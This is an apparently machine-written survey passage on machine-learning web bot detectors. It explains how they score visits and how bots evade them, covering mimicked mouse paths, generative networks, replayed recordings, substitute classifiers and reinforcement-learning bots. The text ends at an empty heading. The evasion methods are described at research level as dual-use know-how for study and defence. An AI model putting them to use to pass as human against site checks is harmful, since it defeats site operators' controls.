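# How well machine-learning bot detectors withstand bots that imitate people

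## How a trained bot detector works and what evading it means

A bot is a program that visits a website automatically, whether or not it does any harm. A bot detector is the system a site uses to label each visit as human or automated. Early detectors were lists of rules. Commercial ones now usually also contain a classifier, a statistical model trained on past visits by people and bots to score new visits. Many bot operators try to make automated visits resemble human ones in the signals the detector measures, which is called mimicry. If the site then accepts the bot as a person, the result is called evasion. A detector's adversarial robustness is how well it keeps its accuracy when operators change their bots to defeat it.

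People run bots for both legitimate and abusive purposes. Search engines need them to index the web, and *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) also counts uptime monitors and accessibility checkers as legitimate bots. *Detection of Advanced Web Bots* (Iliou, Kostoulas and colleagues, 2021) lists abusive uses, including testing stolen logins and credit card numbers, buying up limited stock to resell it, holding goods in shopping carts so that real customers can't buy them, and opening accounts to spread spam or propaganda.

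Web agents fit neither group well. A web agent uses a large language model to decide what to do in a browser. If a user asks for a flight on Friday, for example, the agent opens the airline's page and fills in the form. The airline may want the sale but not want the same software to scrape its fares every ten minutes. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* reports that Thales, a security company, now puts AI agents in a third category beside good and bad bots, because legitimate and malicious automation use the same channels and infrastructure. An honest agent can prove who runs it by signing its requests cryptographically, but not all honest agents do.

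### Why sites stopped relying on puzzles

For years the standard defense was the CAPTCHA, a small test that a person should pass and a program should fail, such as reading warped letters or picking out the pictures with a bus in them. Image and speech recognition improved until programs could pass, so the puzzles grew harder. Iliou and colleagues recount that people with disabilities sometimes struggled with the tests, and that other people felt the tests slowed down their everyday work. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) reports that models able to read both images and text have little trouble with either the text or the picture variety. Fayolle and colleagues describe an older weakness that no better puzzle can fix, the CAPTCHA farm, where low-paid workers solve the puzzles for the bots.

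So sites moved to passive signals, evidence they can collect without asking the visitor to do anything. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, introduced at the end of 2018, returns a risk score for each request without showing a puzzle. Cloudflare, which handles traffic between a large share of websites and their visitors, has gone further in this direction. In *Introducing Precursor*, the company's account of a system it launched in July 2026, Elmore and Wolters argue that a modern bot can look legitimate briefly and pass a single check, but that consistent human behavior over a whole session is harder to fake. They are describing their own product and give no error rates. Sites now use puzzles mostly as a fallback when the passive signals are inconclusive.

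The passive signals come through four channels:

- Behavior is how the visitor moves the mouse, types, scrolls and waits.
- Automation traces are marks left by the software that drives a browser, for example a script variable that exists only when a particular automation tool is running.
- Browser properties are what the browser reveals about itself and its device: screen size, fonts, plugins, graphics output. Together they make up a browser fingerprint.
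- Network traits include the visitor's address, the headers on its requests and its TLS fingerprint, a short code for how the client opens an encrypted connection.

Not every bot produces data in every channel. The simplest ones in the taxonomy of Fayolle and colleagues fetch a page's raw text without a browser, so they run no scripts and produce no mouse movements. A site can catch those by their network traits or by the fact that its script never ran. Browser automation frameworks such as Selenium and Playwright drive a real browser through scripted steps, and most web agents add a language model on top of such a framework. Bots that use a real browser produce data in all four channels, so the detector has to distinguish them from people by the details of that data.

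### One visit through the detector

When a visitor opens a flight-booking page, the server logs the visitor's IP address, the request headers and the opening message of the encrypted connection before anything appears on the screen. The page then loads a script. Cloudflare's version, as Elmore and Wolters describe it, tracks pointer movement, keyboard activity, changes of focus and whether the page is visible, holds these events in memory and sends them in batches. It records the timing of keystrokes but not which keys were pressed. The result is an event stream, a timed list of what happened on the page.

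A classifier can't easily use a raw event stream, so the next step converts the visit into a fixed list of numbers, called features. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a honey site (a website made to receive known bots so that researchers can measure them) and had seven web agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and post in a forum on it. Each visit became 418 numbers describing the browser and 50 describing behavior. The first figure is so large partly because a property with many possible values, such as the name of a graphics card, becomes a separate number for each value, with 1 for the value that matches and 0 for the rest. The behavior features include the gaps between keystrokes and the dwell time of each key, which is how long the visitor holds it down. A visitor who pastes text has no typing rhythm, so those entries are set to −1. Separate yes-or-no features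 record which kinds of interaction took place, so the classifier can also use the absence of an interaction as evidence.

The features go into the classifier. Wang and colleagues used gradient-boosted decision trees, and Cloudflare was using the same family of model by March 2019, according to CatBoost (2019), the software library it relied on. A decision tree is a short chain of yes-or-no questions about the features (is the average gap between keys under some value? did the mouse move before the click?) that ends in a number. One such tree is a poor judge. Boosting adds trees one at a time, and fits each new tree to the errors that the sum of the earlier ones still makes. For a plain human-or-bot decision the total is

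$$F = \eta\,(T_1 + T_2 + \dots + T_M)$$

where $T_m$ is the output of tree number $m$ and $\eta$ is a small factor that keeps any single tree from counting too much. The formula $1/(1+e^{-F})$ then squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1.

Trees are a practical choice because they can use features in different units (milliseconds, pixels, yes or no) without converting them to a common scale. They also pick up combinations of features. A visit with no mouse movement is normal on a phone but odd on a desktop computer, and a tree can check the device first and the mouse movement second. Trees also handle uneven class sizes reasonably well, which was useful here because there were 546 human records and about 1,000 for each agent.

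Training such a detector requires knowing which visits came from bots and which came from people. On the honey site this was easy, because every participant got a private web address that nobody else could guess. A live site has to infer the labels from known attack tools, from who solves a challenge and who gives up, and from complaints. A bot that has always passed as human may well be labeled "human" in the training data.

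The last step is the decision. Cloudflare's documentation page *Bot scores* describes a score from 1 (almost certainly automated) to 99 (almost certainly human). The site's owner writes rules that use the score to allow some requests, block others and challenge those in between. The trained model produces most of the scores, but Cloudflare also uses other checks. A set of fixed rules compares every request against a database of known malicious fingerprints and can assign a 1 outright, a script looks for signs of software-driven browsers, and an optional module flags traffic that departs from the site's usual pattern. A bot has to get past the whole system, which is one reason to be careful with experiments that attack a classifier on its own.

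### Error rates, and why operators hold back

Three numbers describe how well a detector does. The detection rate is the share of bots it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of people it flags. Both depend on the threshold, which is the score at which the operator starts to act. Lowering the threshold catches more bots but also flags more people. The AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen bot as more bot-like than a randomly chosen person. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

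None of the three answers the question an operator actually has, which is how many of the flagged visitors are bots. That depends on how common bots are to begin with. If $p$ is the share of bots among all visits, $d$ the detection rate and $q$ the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{d\,p}{d\,p + q\,(1-p)}$$

The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how common bots are. For example, a detector might catch 95% of bots and wrongly flag 1% of people. If 10% of 100,000 visits are bots, it flags 9,500 bots and 900 people, so 91% of its flags are right. If only 1% are bots, the same detector flags 950 bots and 990 people, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

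The operator can respond by demanding stronger evidence, which lowers the detection rate by an amount that depends on how the scores are spread. If the scores of people and bots both follow bell curves of equal width, cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% lowers this detector's detection rate from 95% to about 81%.

| Bots in 100,000 visits | False-positive rate | Bots flagged | People flagged | Flags that are right | Bots let through |
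|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,500 | 900 | 91% | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 950 | 990 | 49% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 811 | 99 | 89% | 189 |

Moving from the second row to the third makes the flags trustworthy again but nearly quadruples the number of bots that get through. The AUC is about 0.998 in every row, so a detector with an excellent AUC can still miss many bots at the threshold used in practice.

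Plain accuracy, the share of all visits labeled correctly, misleads even more. With 1% bots, a "detector" that calls everyone human is 99% accurate.

Operators seem to prefer missing some bots to blocking real people. In *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence*, which describes the detection engine Cloudflare launched in August 2026, Pope writes that customers can tolerate an occasional missed bot but are harmed when a real visitor is turned away. Before Cloudflare replaces a version of the model, it runs the new one alongside the old one on live traffic without letting it affect anyone, and drops it if it would score real people worse. This caution is sensible for a shop that loses a sale with every false alarm, but it also means the site admits a range of moderately suspicious visits, so a bot can get in without being indistinguishable from a person. Challenges narrow that range, but less effectively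 now that software can solve so many of them.

### How much of the traffic is automated

The base rate matters this much, so it would be good to know it. The published figures disagree, mostly because they count different things.

The broadest recent estimate of bot traffic comes from Cloudflare's public Radar data. Bots made 35.49% of all web requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.13% a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which treats the newest quarter as provisional. Cloudflare's data also produced the headline that bots had overtaken people, based on a figure of 57.2% in June 2026. That figure covers only requests for HTML pages, according to Hello Partner's *Bots have now surpassed human traffic online says Cloudflare CEO* (2026). A person's browser fetches images, style sheets and scripts along with every page,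 while a simple scraper fetches only the page, which probably explains most of the gap. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) puts the automated share of web traffic at more than 53% in 2025. Imperva, which Thales owns, sells bot protection, and TechnologyChecker interprets the 53% figure as describing the traffic Imperva protects, such as logins and checkouts, where bots concentrate.

The number of requests also differs from the number of visitors. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, researcher Sandi Besen points out that one question to a research agent can trigger about 20 searches. Her colleague Rynne Whitnah adds that scrapers and search indexers have, in a sense, long outnumbered people, and that the count misses some human reading because people view cached copies of pages.

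A harder problem with the Radar figure is that it is a detector's output. Cloudflare's *Bot classes* defines bot traffic there as requests with a score from 1 to 29 and counts those scoring 30 or more as human. In the notation above, the published bot share is therefore $d\,p + q\,(1-p)$, not $p$. Bots that evade detection lower it, wrongly flagged people raise it, and nobody can calculate $p$ from it without knowing $d$ and $q$ on live traffic. A change to the detector can also move it. On September 24, 2026, the worldwide share jumped by about two points and stayed up. It rose on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore, which TechnologyChecker takes as a sign that Cloudflare had changed what it classifies as automated. That seems right, though Cloudflare has posted no explanation for that date.

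Bots make about a third of all requests on one very large network, but that figure is a poor guide to the $p$ that any one site should put into the formula. Much of that third comes from crawlers that identify themselves, led by Google's, and a site can recognize those without a classifier. The hard decisions depend on the share of bots among visitors who claim to be people, which will differ between a login page under attack and a quiet blog. Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026) puts malicious bots at 40% of the traffic it observed in 2025, which suggests that $p$ can be very high on the sites that buy protection.

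Web agent traffic is growing fast from a small base. Pogorelec (2026), in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, reports that the bot-detection company DataDome measured a 41.5% rise in AI agent traffic in the third quarter of 2026. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* reports that in 2025 data from HUMAN Security, another bot-detection company, agents and agentic browsers had also grown sharply but were still a tiny percentage of the total.

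### Evasion as a search problem

Write $x$ for a visit and $f(x)$ for the detector's score, with higher meaning more bot-like (the reverse of Cloudflare's scale), and let $t$ be the threshold. The bot's operator wants a visit $x$ such that

$$f(x) < t \quad\text{and}\quad x \text{ completes the task.}$$

To evade a detector, a bot must pass as human and also complete its task. A ticket-buying bot that opens a page and does nothing for a minute may score as perfectly human, but it fails the second requirement because it hasn't bought any tickets.

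Evading a bot detector resembles the best-known problem in adversarial machine learning, in which a researcher alters the pixels of a panda photograph too slightly for a person to notice, but enough that the classifier labels it as something else. The two problems have different constraints. The image attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that pushes $x + \delta$ over the classifier's boundary, with its size limited to $\lVert\delta\rVert \le \delta_{max}$ so that the picture still looks the same. Within that limit, the attacker can make nearly any change, because nearly any grid of pixel values is a valid image. A bot has no size limit, because nobody compares its visit with an earlier, unaltered version. It can change its whole mouse path, pace and browser at once, but the visit must be one that a real client can produce.

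Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) worked out this distinction in general form in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. The problem space contains the actual objects, which here are visits. The feature space contains the lists of numbers that the classifier receives. A function $\varphi$ maps each visit $x$ to its list of numbers, so the visit's score is $f(x) = g(\varphi(x))$, where $g$ is the trained model. The attacker usually cannot run $\varphi$ backwards. Thousands of different mouse paths share the same average speed and number of pauses, and some lists of numbers match no possible visit, such as one where the average gap between keystrokes is longer than the longest gap. An attacker who has calculated an ideal set of features may therefore find that no sequence of real events produces it.

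Changing a bot's behavior also causes other changes, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. A bot that slows its typing to a human pace also takes longer to fill in the form and spends more time on the page. Each of those times may be a separate feature, and changing it might help or spoil the disguise.

The paper names four constraints on any realistic attack. Its own examples come mostly from software, but they carry over:

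- **Available transformations.** The attacker can alter only some things. A bot controls when its own clicks happen but not how the site's server logs the connection.
- **Preserved semantics.** The altered object must still do its job, which for a bot means completing the task.
- **Plausibility.** The object must look genuine to a person who inspects it. Hardly anyone inspects single visits by hand, so on the web much of this work falls to consistency checks, automatic tests of whether two properties of a visit can both be true of one real device.
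- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The attack must survive whatever happens outside the trained model. Cloudflare's fixed rules are a good example, since a visit that fools the classifier is lost anyway if it matches a known bad fingerprint.

The paper's experiment suggests that real-world constraints can't be relied on to protect a classifier by themselves. Using a dataset of about 170,000 Android apps, the researchers automatically rewrote malicious apps so that they still worked but got past a well-known malware classifier, and then past a version hardened against such attacks. Each app took a few minutes on average. It is uncertain how far this result applies to bots, because an app is a finished file that its author can test at leisure, while a visit happens live and the site can respond partway through.

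The definition rightly leaves out intent. Many web agents use an ordinary browser with a generic identity string, and some run on the user's own computer over a home connection, so their address and browser look just like the user's, as Wang and colleagues note. Such an agent can satisfy $f(x) < t$ on those channels without trying to imitate a person.

The score $f(x)$ also depends heavily on the kind of bot being scored. Iliou and colleagues distinguish simple scripts from "moderate" bots, which have a convincing browser fingerprint but move the mouse in straight lines and never pause between pages, and "advanced" bots, which also imitate human browsing. The group's earlier detector, which used server logs, scored above 0.95 in balanced accuracy (the average of the share of bots caught and the share of people correctly passed) on the simple scripts. It scored about 0.55 on the moderate and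 advanced bots, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

### What the attacker knows

The difficulty of the search depends on what the attacker can see. An attacker who has the model can score any number of trial visits in private and send only one that passes. Researchers often assume this access to study the worst case, but attackers facing a commercial detector seldom have it.

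Attackers more often know the features but not the model, because the script that collects the features has to run on the visitor's machine, where a determined person can study it. Cloudflare obfuscates its behavior script and reassembles it for each response, according to Elmore and Wolters. This makes the script harder to study but can't fully hide it. But the server measures network traits itself, so an attacker has to guess which ones count. An attacker who knows the features can collect some human and automated visits, train a substitute classifier on them, and practice against it, hoping that whatever fools the substitute will also fool the original.

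The attacker with the least knowledge sees only whether the site allows, challenges or blocks a visit, but can still learn from this by changing one thing at a time and trying again. Pope, writing from the defender's side, explains that if a detector always gives the same answer to the same input, each attempt gives the attacker a clear yes or no, and enough attempts reveal what the detector will let through. Each attempt also uses up network addresses, accounts and time, and Cloudflare tries to make attackers use more of them. It retrains the model continuously, so that what attackers have learned goes out of date. It can also detect a bot without visibly reacting, so the operator keeps relying on a disguise that has already failed. At launch, Cloudflare had yet to add further rules that appear and disappear at random intervals. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but Pope gives no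 measurements of how much longer an attack takes as a result.

Published tests differ widely in whether the detector is retrained and how much the bots' builders know about it, so their detection rates mean different things. Many use a frozen detector, which researchers test as released, without retraining it on the new bots. If the bots in such a test were built without any knowledge of the detector, a high detection rate shows that it copes with imitation in general. An attacker who can try bots against the detector for a week and keep whatever works may evade it much more often.

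## Mouse and touch movement: generated paths and replayed recordings

A person moving a mouse to a button plans the movement, starts the arm, watches the pointer and corrects its course. The event stream records the resulting delays and corrections. A simple script puts the pointer on the button in one jump or slides it there in a straight line at constant speed. Detectors use this difference. Bot operators who know this either generate human-like paths or replay movements recorded from a real person.

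### What a human movement looks like

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Fitts measured how long people take to reach a target, and found that the time depends on how far away the target is relative to its size. In the form that researchers now use most often, Fitts's law is

$$T = a + b\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{D}{W} + 1\right)$$

where $T$ is the average time, $D$ the distance to the middle of the target and $W$ the target's width. The constants $a$ and $b$ come from measuring a particular group of people with a particular device. Suppose $a$ is 0.1 seconds and $b$ is 0.15 seconds. A button 90 pixels wide and 630 pixels away then takes 0.1 + 0.15 × log₂ 8 = 0.55 seconds. A checkbox only 10 pixels wide at the same distance takes 0.1 + 0.15 × log₂ 64 = 1 second. A bot that needs the same time for both doesn't follow the law. One movement is rarely enough to tell, because the formula gives an average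 and single movements scatter widely around it, but a few dozen clicks may be.

The pointer's speed also rises, peaks and falls during the movement, so a graph of speed against time looks roughly like a bell. Acien, Morales and colleagues (2020), in *BeCAPTCHA-Mouse*, attribute this to opposing muscles, some of which start the movement while others brake it. Close to the button, the pointer slows down and changes direction a little, because the first stroke seldom lands exactly where the person wanted. These small corrections, called corrective submovements, are part of the reason small targets take longer to reach.

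The sigma-lognormal model turns this description into an equation. It comes from Réjean Plamondon's theory of rapid human movements, and researchers used it to verify handwritten signatures before Acien and colleagues applied it to bots. The model treats a movement as a series of overlapping strokes. Each stroke $i$ is a pulse of speed:

$$|\vec v_i(t)| = \frac{D_i}{\sigma_i\sqrt{2\pi}\,(t-t_{0i})}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\bigl(\ln(t-t_{0i})-\mu_i\bigr)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

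Here $D_i$ is the distance the stroke covers, $t_{0i}$ is the moment the command for it goes out, $\mu_i$ sets the delay before the hand responds and $\sigma_i$ sets how spread out the response is. Two more numbers, the angles at which the stroke starts and ends, give its direction. The whole movement is the sum of the $N$ strokes:

$$\vec v(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \vec v_i(t)$$

The pulse follows a lognormal curve, which rises steeply and falls slowly. With $\mu = -1.5$ and $\sigma = 0.3$, for example, the hand has covered 1% of the distance after 0.11 seconds, reaches top speed at 0.20 seconds and has covered 99% at 0.45 seconds, so its speed rises for about 0.09 seconds and falls for about 0.24.

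When Acien and colleagues fitted the model to a human mouse movement, the sum of pulses matched the measured speed almost perfectly, with tall pulses at the start and small ones during the final correction. A straight line drawn by a program gave wider, more symmetric pulses. Enough pulses added together can reproduce almost any smooth curve, so a good fit alone proves little. The number of pulses needed and their shape are the useful evidence.

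### From a path to features

The simplest features describe the path as a whole. Acien and colleagues used a standard set of six as their baseline: duration, distance traveled, straight-line distance from start to end, average angle, average speed, and efficiency, which is the distance traveled divided by the straight-line distance. A pointer that travels 690 pixels to reach a button 600 pixels away has an efficiency of 1.15. A perfectly straight path has an efficiency of 1, which people rarely achieve over any significant distance.

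Another common measure is the entropy of direction. The detector sorts each small step of the path into one of, say, eight compass directions, works out the share $p_k$ of steps in each, and computes

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

A straight path scores 0 bits because all its steps go in one direction. Steps spread evenly over all eight directions would score 3 bits. A human path to a button has one dominant direction with some variation around it, so it scores between the two.

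The sigma-lognormal model provides a more detailed set of features. Acien and colleagues took the six numbers that describe each stroke and calculated the maximum, minimum and mean of each number, separately for the first and second halves of the movement because human strokes differ so much between the two. This gives 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 features, and the number of strokes is the 37th.

Other detectors draw the pointer's path as a small picture, where each pixel's brightness shows how long the pointer spent there, and give it to a neural network of the kind that recognizes objects in photographs. The network learns its own features, which saves the effort of designing them by hand but makes it harder to know what it has learned.

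### Drawing a path, learning one or repeating one

The crudest imitation computes the path from a formula. The operator chooses a line or curve that ends at the target and a rule for the speed along it. A learned generator is a neural network trained on recordings of people to produce new paths in their style. The usual design is a generative adversarial network, in which two networks train against each other: one generates paths from random numbers, and the other classifies paths as generated or human. In a replay, the bot repeats a recorded human movement.

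A bot can aim a drawn or generated path at any button on any page, but the path may contain traces of the program that made it. A replayed path has no such traces because a person made it, but it ends where that person clicked, so the bot misses if the button has moved.

Acien and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment in which a bot learned by trial and error to make mouse movements that systematically fooled Google's reCAPTCHA v3.

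Nearly all the evidence on path imitation comes from bots that researchers built for their own experiments. This is hard to avoid, because site operators can't study imitations they don't detect. Such experiments can show what imitation can achieve, but not how common it is on live sites or how good the attackers' paths are.

Jin, Offutt and colleagues (2013), in *Evasive Bots Masquerading as Human Beings on the Web*, ran one of the early ones. They recorded 35 people using Gmail, Facebook, Twitter, Google News and Blogger, fitted standard probability distributions to the timing and angles of their actions, and had a bot draw its own actions from those distributions. They then measured how close the bot came. For two histograms $H_1$ and $H_2$, such as the human and automated shares of movements in each direction, their distance amounts to

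$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \bigl(H_1(i)+H_2(i)\bigr)\left|\ln\frac{H_1(i)}{H_2(i)}\right|$$

which is 0 when the two are identical. Movement angles turned out to be the difficult part. People resembled each other so closely in this respect that a detector could set a strict threshold, and none of the fitted distributions stayed under it on every site, although the bot did quite well on Facebook and Blogger.

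Jin and colleagues argued that a bot this close to people would evade any existing detector, but that doesn't follow from what they measured. They compared one histogram at a time, and a bot can match people's share of movements in every direction while making them in an order that no person would. They also chose not to run the bot against a trained detector. It did pass some yes-or-no checks on their own test site (whether the mouse moved at all, whether any keys were pressed).

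### Detectors trained on artificial paths

Acien and colleagues did train detectors, using about 5,000 human movements, 5,000 drawn paths and 5,000 paths from a learned generator. The human movements, each running from one click to the next, came from recordings of 58 people who repeatedly clicked a sequence of eight buttons over one to three months. The drawn paths combined three shapes with three speed profiles: constant speed, acceleration only, and acceleration followed by braking. The main classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many separately trained decision trees.

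The speed profile mattered most. Curved paths that sped up and then braked fooled the classifier up to 17% of the time when it was given only one movement. The classifier was also less accurate on short movements, which have less room for acceleration, braking and correction. With the 37 stroke features, accuracy was about 99% on straight lines and fell to 94.7% on the hardest curves. Adding the six simple features raised accuracy to at least 98% on every kind of path.

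The learned generator did worse than expected. Its paths looked very much like human ones, including the acceleration and the final correction. But the classifier distinguished them from human paths with 98% accuracy using the stroke features, which was higher than its accuracy on the curves with human-like speed. It was evidently using regularities in the generator's output that people don't notice, so a path that looks human to people may be no help against a trained detector.

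Detectors in the experiment were also much more accurate when they had trained on artificial paths as well as human ones. A model trained only on human movements, which flagged whatever looked unusual, was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 98.2% for a model trained on both.

This is a big difference, but the second model was tested on the same ten kinds of artificial path it had trained on, so the result shows that a detector can learn to recognize familiar generators. In a smaller test of an unfamiliar kind of path, the researchers took the half of the adversarial pair that judges paths, which had trained only on human movements and the generator's output, and tested it on the drawn curves. The largest version scored about 90% and smaller versions between 57% and 81%, while similar networks trained on drawn curves reached about 98%. Some of what a detector learns from one kind of imitation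 therefore carries over to another, but how much depends on the detector.

The human data was also quite uniform. Everyone did the same clicking task, and the researchers split the movements at random, so the same people could appear in both training and testing. On a live site, a detector would probably mistake more people for bots, because it would not have been trained on those visitors and they would have different devices and habits. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) notes that this generation of detectors was also built on the assumption that every visitor was either a person or a conventional bot. A web agent's movements may resemble neither group in the training data.

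### When the bot has its own generator

*Web Bot Detection Evasion Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (Iliou, Kostoulas and colleagues, 2021) examines whether it helps a site to know exactly how an attacker generates its paths. In the study, the bot and the detector use the same technique but different data. Christos Iliou's group also developed the detector for simple and advanced bots discussed earlier.

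The researchers used two sets of recordings. In one, 27 people browsed a site with 110 pages copied from Wikipedia. In the other, 600 people drew the digits 0 to 9 on a phone's touchscreen. The researchers divided the people in each set into three groups. The detector learned human movement from the first group's recordings. The second group's recordings trained a generator that supplied the detector with artificial examples. The third group's recordings trained another generator, with the same design and settings, that produced the bots' movements. The researchers then rotated the groups and repeated the experiment.

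| Type of movement | Detection rate on paths from the detector's own generator | Detection rate on paths from the bots' generator | Range across rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 99.9% | 45.2% | 13.9% to 69.3% |
| Touch | 99.5% | 93.7% | 92.5% to 95.0% |

The mouse-movement detector caught nearly every path from the generator it was trained against, but missed more than half of the paths from a generator of identical design trained on other people's movements. It seems to have learned the peculiarities of one trained generator instead of what separates artificial movement from human movement. *BeCAPTCHA-Mouse* used training and test paths from the same generator, so its high scores may not hold for other generators, even those of the same design.

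The touch result is much better for the defender. Iliou and colleagues attribute the gap to people varying much more in how they move around a web page than in how they draw a 7. A site could use this by asking for a specific gesture, but it would then be interrupting its visitors with a test again.

The 45.2% figure is uncertain because each mouse generator trained on the sessions of only nine people, and the detection rate varied by more than 55 percentage points depending on which nine. The researchers also gave generated pictures of mouse movements directly to the classifier, which makes this a feature-space attack in the terms of Pierazzi and colleagues. No browser carried out the movements, and converting a coarse picture back into a timed series of mouse events could add new traces of automation or blur the human-like ones.

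The follow-up, *Web Bot Detection Evasion Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), trained bots with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward or penalty, and adjusts. Here the feedback was whether the detector had caught the bot. The bots evaded a trained detector, and when the researchers retrained it on the bots' new behavior, the bots learned to evade the retrained version too. As Iliou (2022) explains in *Machine Learning Based Detection and Evasion Techniques for Advanced Web Bots*, the bots changed their browsing, which the detector judged from the server's logs, rather than their mouse paths. The result is still relevant to movement because the method doesn't depend on the type of signal, but it doesn't measure how quickly a bot can learn to move a mouse like a person.

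Touch detectors outside the digit-drawing task have done less well. Phones have no pointer movement between taps, so a detector relies on the curve of a swipe, the duration and pressure of contact, and sometimes motion-sensor data. Unmodified phone agents are easy to spot because they tend to swipe in very straight lines and tap for almost no time. But in a laboratory test in *ActReal* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), detectors trained on touch events adapted from real ones still accepted 77.7% of such events, at a threshold meant to reject about 5% of genuine events.

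### Forging one person's movements

Some systems use mouse movement for user authentication, to check that the person at the computer is still the account owner. Their error rates don't apply to bot detection. But attacks on these systems also test artificial paths against a trained classifier, and the test is demanding because the paths have to resemble a specific person's movements.

Tan, Iacovazzi and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Remote User Authentication Using Behavioural Mouse Dynamics*, assumed an attacker who has secretly recorded the owner's mouse movements but can't see the classifier or its decisions. They attacked two classifiers on each of two public datasets, Balabit with 10 people and TWOS with 23. One classifier was a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between owner and stranger using 64 features. The other was a neural network that took the sequence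 of speeds directly as input.

| Share of forged paths accepted | Balabit, feature-based | Balabit, neural network | TWOS, feature-based | TWOS, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random from the owner's movement statistics | 62% | 32% | 39% | 26% |
| Learned generator | 38–54% | 55–69% | 38–39% | 39–41% |
| Adjusted against a substitute classifier of another type | 69–70% | 34–41% | 34–35% | 36–43% |
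| Adjusted against a substitute of the same type | 92% | 82% | 67% | 59% |
| *For comparison: equal error rate* | 23% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

The bottom row gives a baseline for the others. It shows the equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where the system rejects the owner as often as it accepts a stranger. On TWOS the neural network would accept 29% of ordinary strangers at that threshold, so a forgery that passes 26% of the time does no better than an ordinary stranger. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that these classifiers were mediocre. A better one from earlier research had equal error rates of 10% and 13% on the same datasets.

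The substitute classifiers made the largest difference. By practicing against one, an attacker who correctly guessed the detector's type of model could get most forgeries accepted. After a wrong guess, the attacker did about as well as one who only imitated the owner.

Tan and colleagues give a reason why imitation falls short. These systems rejected the real owner fairly often, and they would reject a perfect copy of the owner's movements just as often. A path adjusted against a substitute classifier can pass more often than the owner does, because it only has to be accepted by the system, not resemble the owner's movements.

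In bot detection this ceiling is much higher. If a site wrongly flags 1% of people, a perfect imitation of human movement gets through 99% of the time. The bot can also imitate any person. Both differences favor the bot, so the table probably understates how well good imitation could work against a bot detector of similar quality.

### Replays, and what a site can remember

A classifier that looks for artificial movement can't detect an exact replay of a person's movement, because the acceleration and corrections are genuine. A detector has to check instead whether the movement is wrong for the page or matches one the site has already received.

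*How Effective Is Mouse Dynamics Against Web Bots?* (2026), a study from Istanbul Technical University, tested three layers of defense against synthetic mouse paths and replayed recordings. The researchers built two websites and collected mouse data on them. Some replays used recordings from the site under attack, and others used recordings from the other site. The first layer of defense was a group of trained models that evaluated behavior. The second compared each new movement with stored ones. The third checked whether the pattern of clicks made sense for the page.

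Of the trained models, a random forest caught every synthetic path and most replays from the other site. It caught those replays because the two sites asked visitors to do tasks of different complexity, so movements recorded on one looked out of place on the other. Models trained without labeled examples of bots had trouble with these replays because they were recordings of real people. The simple click check was a workable defense here too, since it flags visitors who click where there is nothing to click, largely regardless of how human their movement looks.

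Replays from the same site remove this mismatch. The layer that compares movements with stored ones was essential against those replays, and it worked. The researchers concluded that a site needs all three layers. The perfect score on synthetic paths calls for some caution, because the detector of Iliou and colleagues did badly against a generator it had not trained on. This study, too, tested laboratory bots on purpose-built sites.

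The comparison uses dynamic time warping, a way to measure how far apart two recordings are when one may run faster or slower than the other. It pairs up the points of recordings $a$ and $b$ in order, allows one point to match several, and looks for the pairing with the smallest total distance. The cost of the best pairing up to point $i$ of one and point $j$ of the other is

$$C(i,j) = d(a_i,b_j) + \min\{\,C(i-1,j),\;C(i,j-1),\;C(i-1,j-1)\,\}$$

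where $d$ is the distance between two points. The sequences 1, 3, 5 and 1, 1, 3, 5 have a distance of 0, because the first 1 can match both of the others. A bot that replays a movement with an extra pause therefore still produces a match.

Detecting replays by their similarity to earlier sessions works only if people don't repeat themselves too exactly. To test this, Sadeghpour and Vlajic (2023), in *ReMouse Dataset*, had 100 people play the same simple catching game repeatedly. No two sessions were identical, even from the same person. The distance between each player's closest pair of consecutive sessions ranged from 64 to 2,392. The smallest reported distance between any two sessions was about 20, while an exact copy would score 0. That leaves some room for a threshold between people and replays, but the data contain no replay bots, so they can't show how much an attacker would have to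 alter a recording to cross it. A game with a moving target also encourages more varied movement than a login page, where a regular visitor makes almost the same movement each time.

A more basic limit is that a stored history can only match a new movement to one it already contains. If an attacker records a person on another computer and replays the recording on the site, the first replay looks like a new person, because the movement is a real person's and the site has no earlier copy. The comparison can catch the recording only from its second use.

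To avoid detection by this defense, an operator therefore needs a new recording for each visit. An operator with 1,000 recordings who makes 50,000 visits has to reuse recordings at least 49,000 times. This could ruin a large scraping operation while barely affecting someone who wants to break into one valuable account. The defense also requires a lot of computation. Comparing two recordings of 1,000 points each means filling in a table of a million entries, so comparing a single visit with 100,000 stored recordings means filling in 100 billion. In practice a site would have to narrow the search, for instance to recordings from the same page or account, and would miss copies of any others.

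A site can change the page to stop a bot from replaying a fresh recording. *Machine Learning-Based Defences Against Advanced 'Session-Replay' Web Bots*, a York University thesis, proposes randomizing the layout so that a recorded movement no longer ends on the right button. The bot then has to adapt the recording or generate a new path, which loses the main advantage of a replay. The drawback is that regular visitors also have to look for the button.

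## Typing rhythm, time on page and the pace of a visit

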